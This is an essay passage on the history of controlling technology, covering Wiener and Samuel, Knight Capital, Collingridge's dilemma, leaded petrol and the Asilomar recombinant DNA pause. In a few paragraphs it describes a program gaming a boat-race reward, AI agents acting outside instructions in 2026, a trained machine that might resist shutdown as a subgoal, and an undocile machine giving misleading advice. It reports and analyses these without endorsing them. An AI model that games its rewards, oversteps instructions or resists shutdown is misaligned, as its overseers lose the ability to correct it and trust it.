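
Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment things start to go wrong. The condition resembles the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, with understanding as a separate step.

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 40,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, and each costs five cents to make, it wastes $2,000 a day. An owner with $300,000 to spare would be ruined after 150 days, about a month before he notices the problem.

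A monthly stock count would save him. He might need 30 days to notice the surplus, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the machines, and he would lose $92,000 over those 46 days. But if the factory overproduced ten times as fast, he would be ruined after 15 days, before the monthly count, even though he was just as competent and his stop button worked just as well.

A real case of this kind occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. New software accidentally set off an old, defective function in the system that sent the firm's orders to the stock market, and the system then failed to register when it had filled an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* found that the system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight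 was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares, according to Advisor.ca. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the firm lost more than $460 million, which brought it close to bankruptcy.

The system made nearly 1,500 trades a second, and the loss averaged over $10 million for each minute of the fault. To keep the loss below $100 million, Knight's staff would have had just under ten minutes to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act. This figure is rough because trading losses do not build up evenly. Understanding the fault was a large part of the problem. At one point staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too.

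Knight also missed a chance to act before the market opened. One of its internal systems generated 97 automated messages, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The SEC found that emails sent before the open had identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those that had come in.

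An automatic check of that kind could have worked as fast as the trading system. People would still have done the noticing, understanding and deciding, but in advance, when they designed the check. But it would catch only the kinds of failure somebody had thought of. Adding a human reviewer would not have solved the problem, because no reviewer can keep up with 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's system did not learn and was not intelligent in any interesting sense, so Wiener's condition applies even to quite simple machines. Learning makes the condition harder to meet, because people can then take longer to understand what has gone wrong. Wiener wrote that people's understanding of their machines should generally develop in step with the machines' performance.

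### Obedience and purpose

Wiener next wrote that owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek slave who came to direct his less intelligent Roman master. He thought the future Butler had described would come nearer as machines became more capable.

Wiener's comparison of machines to Greek slaves proves less than he wanted, because a slave had interests of his own before anybody enslaved him, and a machine need not have any. But a weaker version of the argument is sound. An owner who gives detailed orders gets little benefit from a servant's intelligence. To benefit more, he has to leave more decisions to the servant, and his instructions then determine less of what happens.

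Wiener also worried about machines that do exactly what people ask. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if a machine works too fast for people to interfere, "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is what we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A machine could not learn from real nuclear wars when to launch missiles, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if their rules for victory left out something that mattered, it might win by those rules and destroy the country. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he added that people needed systems to tell them what would happen if they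 pressed the button, and when not to press it.

Samuel's paper contained a harmless version of this problem. He had told the program to treat having more pieces than its opponent as good. If he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Practice would not correct the mistake, since the program could only learn to give its pieces away more skilfully. A machine with a wrong goal can therefore become more dangerous as it learns to pursue that goal better.

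Wiener ended his article by arguing that science develops too slowly for any scientist to see more than a small part of where the work is leading. Fifty years in the development of science, he wrote, are like a day in the life of a person. He agreed with the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that people should therefore use every new power as fast as they can.

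This is a more modest demand than the bans von Neumann thought impossible. Wiener accepted in the 1964 interview that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, which he compared to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he said people could still decide when to use that knowledge, and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they had made it. This leaves the problem of rivalry largely unsolved, and Wiener gave no rule for how long to wait or who should decide.

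### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960 and denied that it had anything like a will. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

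Surprising results do not refute this. A person can write a simple rule and fail to foresee where it leads after a million steps, but the steps still follow from the rule. Burck's article in Fortune gives Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him. The program used no information or technique that a person could not know, but it had a reliable memory, great accuracy and enough speed to do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

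Samuel expected programs that changed their own rules, and even programs that told one machine how to design a more powerful one. But he thought people would first have to show a machine how to do these things, which would require them to understand more than they already did. Human control would therefore grow with the machines' power. If Samuel was right, this would meet Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance, because nobody could build the more powerful machine without that understanding.

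Samuel also had a good point about responsibility. If people say the machine wanted to do something, they may overlook whoever chose its goal and decided to switch it on. Wiener largely agreed. In a 1964 interview he said that it would be suicide, not murder, if machines got the upper hand, and that the main danger was intellectual laziness.

Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was asking whether people could correct the results in time. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will and only follows its instructions, but its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel could therefore be completely right about the machine without the owner being any safer.

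Samuel recognised one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is wrong, because the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and 100 to 10,000 connections per cell give a cost of about $10 billion to $1 trillion.

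Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he held this view for the rest of his career. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and said Wiener's fears were largely unjustified. By then, computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had taken over.

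Wiener had been much calmer in the earlier paper, from 1952, where he wrote that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from an independent will. Samuel noted that Wiener had based this view on a belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel admitted that the gap had narrowed greatly and that computers would enter many of the fields Wiener had thought closed to them. He still accepted Wiener's 1952 conclusion, although these admissions weakened one of the main reasons for it.

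### Good's condition

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes, considered what would happen if machines overtook people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

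Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. In a passage published by Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat points out that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. So although Good saw the same danger as Wiener, he was in more of a hurry.

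His condition is hard to use as a plan. If the machine is docile, people already have much of the control they want it to help them get. If it is not, its advice may be wrong or deliberately misleading, and they would have to check that advice despite understanding the subject less well than the machine does. A docile machine could still help its makers control a more powerful successor, but only if they could tell in time that it was docile.

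### Programs that people train

Developers of today's leading AI systems choose the general design of a neural network, a large collection of data and some measures of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of weights until the system does well, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Samuel knew of this approach in 1959. He thought it should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off, so he chose a more efficient method in which a person designed the program for one task. He also admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for his program to invent its own features, which neural networks now do routinely.

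Samuel was right that there is no magic involved. A trained system behaves as it does because of its design, its training and the situation in which people put it, and people remain responsible for all of these. But his reason for expecting control to grow has failed, because developers can build a more capable system by using more data and computing power, without first understanding how it will work. Wiener's warning that such methods take "an effective understanding" of the machine's steps out of its designer's mind was an exaggeration in 1960, when Samuel could print out the leading weights and see what each one meant. It fits a network with billions of weights much better, because most of those weights mean nothing to a reader.

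Machines have also clearly shown originality. Wiener had predicted that the board game Go would continue to challenge engineers. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, it made a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

Wiener's warning about purpose has held up just as well. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same targets again and again. The boat repeatedly caught fire, but the program still scored more than people who finished the race. As Samuel would have said, the researchers had put in everything the program needed to do this, but it was not what they wanted.

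Wiener's argument from slavery has held up less well. Companies have made their models both more capable and better at following instructions, so intelligence and obedience can increase together for a while. Obedience is still incomplete, as the AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026 showed, but Wiener gave no good reason to think that every gain in intelligence must reduce obedience.

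Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" could cover a danger he did not discuss. A machine with a goal may need to achieve other things first, and one of them may be to keep running. It could then resist being switched off even if it had no will and all its purposes derived from its makers'. Samuel expected people to specify the rules by which a machine derived such intentions, which would have given them a chance to exclude this one. Nobody writes those rules for a trained system, so developers have to test it for unwanted intentions, and they may not find them all before it is in use.

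## Why the effects of a technology are hard to foresee: arguments from 1957 to 1980

Wiener believed that no scientist could see more than a small part of where the work was leading. The philosopher Karl Popper had already gone further, claiming to prove that nobody can predict the course of history, because nobody can know in advance what people will discover. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, assumed that people would often fail to foresee a technology's effects and asked how they could keep control of it anyway.

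### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict where it is going. His main target was Marxism, which he had briefly supported as a teenager. He first published the essays that became *The Poverty of Historicism* in the 1940s, but later decided that they had only shown historicism to be a poor method. When the book came out in 1957, he added what he considered a refutation. In outline, it says:

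1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. Relations between the great powers after 1945 depended on nuclear fission, which scientists discovered only at the end of 1938.

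The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is more controversial. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from an American free-market institute, says Popper argued that if people could predict a future discovery, they would already know it, so it would not be a future discovery. The essay objects that this only spells out what "future knowledge" means. It compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer he doesn't know. The professor's reason is true, but a student might still know every answer. In the same way, Popper's definition cannot prove that there is anything left to discover. The essay accepts that there is, but because of past surprises, not logic.

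Popper had a better reason. He argued that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A society that tried to work out its future discoveries in full would have to do the research, and it would then have made the discoveries instead of predicting them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defended this idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, and the man invents it by explaining it.

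This defence covers the content of an invention but not its purpose. The man could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire points out that some people predicted television around 1900 without knowing how to build one. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in a 1914 novel, although he imagined that they would keep exploding for days. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, did worse in 1933 when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

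Even if both premises are true, Popper's conclusion follows only for events that new knowledge could change. The people who will be 60 in 2050 are already alive, so a statistician can estimate their number fairly well. Popper accepted this limit. He wrote that his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions.

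Mises Wire adds that someone who cannot know the whole future might still know one important thing about it, such as that capitalism is doomed. Popper could reply that an unforeseen discovery might save capitalism. A Marxist would then have the difficult task of showing that no discovery could.

### What people can still predict

Popper distinguished between conditional predictions (if one thing happens, another will follow) and prophecies (something will happen). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses centuries ahead only because the solar system, unlike societies, keeps repeating the same motions and almost nothing disturbs it.

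A doctor in 1920 could not have known which chemicals engineers would put in fuel. But the doctor could have said what a particular poison would do to people who breathed it, because such a warning requires no knowledge of future discoveries.

Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, and many people expected supersonic travel to become normal, but today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

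His argument also allows for probabilities. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that researchers will cure a certain disease within ten years, without being able to describe the cure. Her forecasts are useful if about a fifth of the events she rates at 20% happen. Forecasts for the next year or two are usually safer, because discoveries have less time to upset them and next year's products mostly use what engineers already know. Probabilities are much harder to check for events that have never happened.

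Popper's remedy was "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers pursue one specific goal at a time, look for unwanted effects and correct them, much as scientists test a theory and drop it if it fails. He wanted governments to deal with problems that nearly everyone recognised, such as poverty or disease, instead of rebuilding society to match an ideal.

This works well for a new bus timetable, because passengers complain within days and the company can bring back the old one. It works badly if the harm takes decades to appear or the victims cannot tell what caused it. A small change can also spread widely before anyone checks it. Adding a little lead to petrol must have looked like a modest, practical improvement.

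### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that the later difficulty is partly one of power. People may understand what is wrong and still be unable to change it.

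The main reason is entrenchment. Once a technology is in wide use, companies design other products to work with it, workers learn to use it, and customers arrange their lives around it. Changing the technology then means changing all of this too, and the people this would burden have good reason to resist.

Firms or countries may compete so hard to improve one technology that they stop looking for alternatives. Large projects are also expensive to abandon, because they take years to build, cost a lot before they produce anything and need their own infrastructure. Collingridge applied this argument to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

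He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. An electricity company expects demand to grow and, to be safe, builds more large power stations than it is likely to need. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast appears correct and the company builds more. Saving energy looks risky because everyone judges mistakes by the danger of running short.

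When such a circle breaks, the financial losses can be large. In the early 1970s, American utilities planned for electricity demand to keep doubling roughly every ten years. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and the utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors.

Collingridge thought that experts often made these problems harder to correct. Governments and large organisations paid for much of their work, and experts tended to be too optimistic and to defend the technology they knew. Secrecy protected their claims from criticism. He did not expect experts to be neutral or to agree, and he saw nothing wrong with a scientist arguing for a policy, as long as others could challenge the arguments.

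### Lead in petrol

The history of leaded petrol supports Collingridge's account of entrenchment, but it fits less well with his claim that people learn of the harm too late. An engine gets more out of its fuel by compressing it more before lighting it, but at high compression the fuel can ignite too soon, which is called knocking. In 1921 researchers at General Motors tried a lead compound to prevent this. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, they expected to make more money from lead than from the other additives already available. In 1923 the engineer Thomas Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take 20% of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

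People had known since Roman times that lead harms the nervous system. In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. The following year the US government held a one-day meeting on leaded petrol, and many experts warned of the likely effects on health, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

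The government let sales continue. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory received money from the lead and car industries, became the leading authority on the subject. His findings led to a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling note that the danger of letting a few experts dominate a field became known as the "Kehoe problem".

Carmakers designed engines to suit leaded petrol. A reader asked Commercial Motor (1970), a British trade magazine, whether lead-free petrol would force engines to use lower compression and burn more fuel. The magazine explained that lead was added to allow higher compression. Removing it would therefore affect refineries, carmakers and drivers as well as the companies that sold the additive.

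Catalytic converters, a newer technology, helped to get lead out of petrol. They clean a car's exhaust, but Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* describes how lead stops them working, so cars that had them needed unleaded petrol. The medical evidence against lead also improved. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that schoolchildren with more lead in their teeth tended to do worse on a range of psychological and educational measures.

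Most Western countries phased out leaded petrol between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, according to the European Environment Agency. The United States let refineries trade permits for the lead they used, so those that could give it up cheaply did so first. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Newell and Kerr, 2003) studied American refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that this trading encouraged more efficient decisions about new equipment. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

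Entrenchment also influenced the choice of replacement. Oil companies chose the chemical MTBE partly because they could make it at their refineries and send the mixture through existing pipelines. MTBE later leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater in the United States.

Experts warned of the harm from lead while the industry was still small enough to stop. They could not yet prove that low doses harmed the public, and the government in effect left the burden of proof with them. The long delay therefore had more to do with that burden than with a lack of foresight.

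Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similarly argues that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. He finds that governments have coped best with risks whose causes they already understood, though they typically acted late. They have had much more trouble when scientists discovered an entirely new way for something to cause harm, such as car exhaust forming smog.

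### Technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge advised societies to rely less on prediction and to choose technologies that would be easy to correct if the choice proved wrong. He saw this as an alternative to banning new technologies or putting up with whatever happens. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and correct it quickly and cheaply, and the mistake should cost little in the meantime. He called the cost of correcting it the "control cost".

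Suppose an electricity company may need another 1,000 megawatts of capacity over the next ten years. One large power station would cost $1 billion. Ten small ones would cost $120 million each, or $1.2 billion in all, but the company could order them one at a time. If it needs all the capacity, the large station saves $200 million. If it needs only 400 megawatts, it can stop after four small stations, which cost $480 million, and save $520 million.

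On these figures, the small stations would be cheaper on average if the chance of needing only 400 megawatts were above about 28%. Collingridge distrusted such probabilities because he thought they hid how little anyone knew. The company can avoid them by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes, $200 million and $520 million. This comparison assumes that the company can build small stations quickly enough when it needs them.

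Small units can still be hard to withdraw when many are in use. A driver can sell a car in a day, but a country with millions of cars cannot easily change the fuel they all use. Collingridge's test therefore has to apply to the whole system as well as to each purchase.

Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly quote Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedy. They also criticize the remedy. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology would affect to share power over it, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to identify those groups in advance or how to give the weaker ones real influence. Vetoes can also protect an entrenched technology. Leaded petrol, for example, might have lasted even longer if its makers had held a veto.

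Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps are enough for a problem such as climate change, which may require large, rapid changes. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that the difficulty remains.

Later scholars tried to make better use of the early period, when change is still easy. In 2014 David Guston, an American political scientist, described "anticipatory governance" as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It involves imagining several plausible futures without having to predict which one will happen, bringing the public into the discussion, and having social scientists work alongside the researchers developing the technology.

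Such exercises can reveal harms that specialists have overlooked, and they suit technologies whose effects depend heavily on how people use them. They cannot cover a future that nobody imagines. Genus and Stirling add that public discussions have often been marginal, while companies and governments made the main decisions elsewhere, sometimes earlier. At the 1925 meeting on lead, the people who gave the right warnings had no power to stop sales.

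### Failures that cannot be corrected

Popper and Collingridge relied on learning from mistakes, which is no help if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe. Even when less is at stake, people who run power grids and similar systems cannot let them fail just to learn from the failure. The STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think* criticises "the happy-talk of trial-and-error learning" about such systems, and observes that an operator who avoids a failure through ignorance has not made the system reliable.

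People can sometimes learn from small failures instead. Airlines and nuclear plants record minor faults and near misses, and engineers build in several layers of protection so that one fault does not become a disaster. Parson argues that this has worked well. He counts about 35 early deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and a projected 4,000 or so later cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. Its safety record is much better than many people feared in the 1970s, although a half-built reactor is still an expensive mistake to correct.

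This approach fails if small faults do not resemble the large one, or if the large one comes first. Parson himself warns that a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a time to judge a very rare risk.

Parson's example of a risk that is hard to correct is gene editing at home, with kits that cost about $200 when he was writing. If thousands of people can make new microbes, a government can either act early, at the research stage, or hope that nothing goes wrong. Parson would act early, with strict controls that regulators could loosen or change as they learned more. He admits that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical experts and raise questions of democratic legitimacy.

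Collingridge's simpler answer was to avoid decisions that people cannot make in small steps. That is good advice for a society that can do without the technology, but it would have been little use in 1946, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to do without the atomic bomb.

### The dilemma applied to AI

In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) use Collingridge's dilemma to argue for early regulation, with the European Union's AI Act as their model. They quote his remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". But if people cannot foresee the need for change, they also do not know which early rules to write, so the dilemma alone supports regulating early no more than it supports waiting.

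Parts of the AI Act resemble his remedy. Eguiluz and colleagues describe "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test systems under supervision and authorities can stop a trial that causes serious harm. This is a way to find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. Fixed risk categories resemble his remedy less, unless lawmakers can easily revise them.

The paper's history of air safety also counts against a strict reading of the dilemma. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years, the chance in the United States or the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation for much of this improvement, most of which came when air travel was already well established.

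*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of laws to change more slowly than technology, and treats the two as separate problems that make each other worse. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, goes further and uses "pacing" as another name for the dilemma. But a parliament that could pass a law in a day would still not know which law to pass about an unfamiliar technology, and lead was hard to remove even though it spread over decades. Demos Helsinki also traces the dilemma to a lack of trust between developers and the rest of society. More trust might help people share what they know, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet.

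Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, criticise the AI Act for assuming that regulators can define and measure risks in advance, a criticism Collingridge would probably have shared. They write mainly about quantum computing and propose a "Quantum Risk Simulator" that would continually update the probabilities of various harms. They also suggest the simulator as a blueprint for AI.

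Constant updating is sensible, but the comparison with quantum physics adds little. A physicist cannot predict the result of a single quantum measurement even with full information, whereas regulators usually lack information they could gather. The simulator would also represent uncertainty as probabilities, which Collingridge thought misleading when people know very little.

All these papers treat AI, or a whole field of technology, as one thing that becomes entrenched at one time. Parson lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that the name can obscure real differences in risk. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system may find the system hard to give up, even if the developer can easily alter it. Collingridge's questions apply to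 each of these cases, but the answers will differ.

### In detail, in kind or at all

People who say that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology may mean that nobody can foresee them in detail, in kind or at all. The first claim is nearly always true. In 1925 no doctor could have said how much lead children would absorb from traffic fifty years later, or how it would affect their schoolwork. Von Neumann's remark that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong fits this claim well. Because the details are so hard to foresee, there is reason to keep measuring the effects and to write rules that people can revise.

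People can foresee the kind of effect in some cases but not in others. Midgley, who helped put lead into petrol, also led the work that introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930. They seemed much safer than the gases they replaced because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody knew that they would damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in 1974. Even so, a chemist in 1930 might have warned that such a stable gas would build up in the air. That would not have justified a ban, but it would have been a good reason to measure the gas as production grew.

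It is often harder to foresee what kind of effects a technology will have when those effects depend on how people respond, especially if the technology has many uses. Parson gives the example of smartphones, which changed how teenagers behave as well as how they make calls. Engineers could have tested the phones thoroughly without learning much about how they would change teenagers' behavior.

People can foresee some effects of a technology, as the warnings about lead show. If they could foresee none, that would not help them decide what to do, because they would have no more reason to fear a technology than to welcome it. Even Collingridge's remedy needs some foresight, because the electricity company has to predict that it can stop after four small power stations and that it could not get its money back on a large one.

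## Learning before release: from recombinant DNA to mirror life, 1973 to the present

When people cannot foresee what a technology will do, they can sometimes hold it back while they find out. Biologists tried this in 1974 with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The year before, a team led by Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown how to put such DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA every time it divided.

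The bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. A gene inserted into it might therefore spread among people or animals. Scientists who heard about the new work at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The academy set up a committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, that included Boyer and Cohen.

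### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

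The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to use the pause to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the following year. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause.

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

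| Risk | Example | Main precautions, each level adding to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
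| Moderate | Copying unstudied DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the cleverest part of the scheme because they made safety depend less on people using air locks and gloves properly. A bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is much safer even if somebody spills it. The scientists also wanted to use carrier DNA that could not move into other bacteria. They thought these biological barriers could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, though researchers would have to test the barriers before relying on them.

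Some experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at first and expected to change it as they learned more. They listed what they did not know, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether added DNA would help them survive. Molecular biologists did not usually study these questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

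### What the tests found

The NIH issued its first rules in June 1976. For many experiments, they required a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A spill of a billion such cells could still leave about ten alive, so physical barriers remained necessary. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, produced a strain that could not build its cell wall without a chemical missing from the human gut.

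Even the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, survived poorly in the human gut. Volunteers who swallowed large doses stopped excreting it within days. In 1977 specialists in gut infections reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to accidentally turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tried to bring about what Berg's committee had feared. Working in a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. None of the mice caught the virus. Polyoma does not make people ill, so Rowe and Martin could run the test without endangering themselves.

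Basic research also helped. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of animals usually contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make a working protein in a bacterium. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest containment level. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

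Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists mostly knew one another. Most of these laboratories depended on public money, which the NIH could withdraw. The general halt lasted only seven months, and scientists who wanted to get back to work had good reason to do the safety tests. No industry yet had products to sell. The NIH rules that followed were harder to comply with. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco admitted copying a rat insulin gene with carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and said they had destroyed the result. The following year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on human insulin because the laboratory had the required level of containment.

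### Scientists deciding for everyone

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. The organisers had invited journalists and a few lawyers, but biologists set the agenda and wrote the conclusions. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which many outsiders cared about more than laboratory safety. Some of the scientists making these decisions also stood to gain from the technology. Stanford had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

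Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more democratic method. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board heard arguments for several months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

Their agreement with the scientists suggests that the rules were reasonable. It also weakens the excuse that the subject was too technical for non-scientists to judge. Biologists were well qualified to estimate the chance that a bacterium would escape, but they had no special authority to decide how much risk their neighbours should accept.

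### The value of waiting

In the year of Berg's letter, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) published a general argument for delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows what it will be worth in future. Development cannot be undone, so preserving the land has extra value if people expect to learn more, because they can still develop it later.

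Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. It brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it is unsafe. Its maker can release it now, or wait and test it, which reduces the benefit of a safe product to 90. If the tests find a danger, the maker abandons the product and neither gains nor loses.

| Choice | Average result if safe (80%) | Average result if unsafe (20%) | Expected value |
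|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait; tests catch every unsafe product | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait; tests catch half | 90 | −150 | 42 |
| Wait; tests catch none | 90 | −300 | 12 |

If d is the share of unsafe products that the tests catch, waiting is worth

0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − d) = 12 + 60d

Waiting is better than releasing now when 12 + 60d is more than 20, or when d is above 8/60 (about 13%). Even quite poor tests are therefore worth waiting for, because an unsafe product does much more harm than a short delay.

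Economists measure the advantage in two ways, and Traeger (2014) relates them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. With perfect tests, the learning is worth 60, the difference between waiting with tests and waiting without them (72 − 12). The net value of waiting is 52, the difference between waiting with tests and releasing now (72 − 20). The two values differ by 8, the average loss from the delay.

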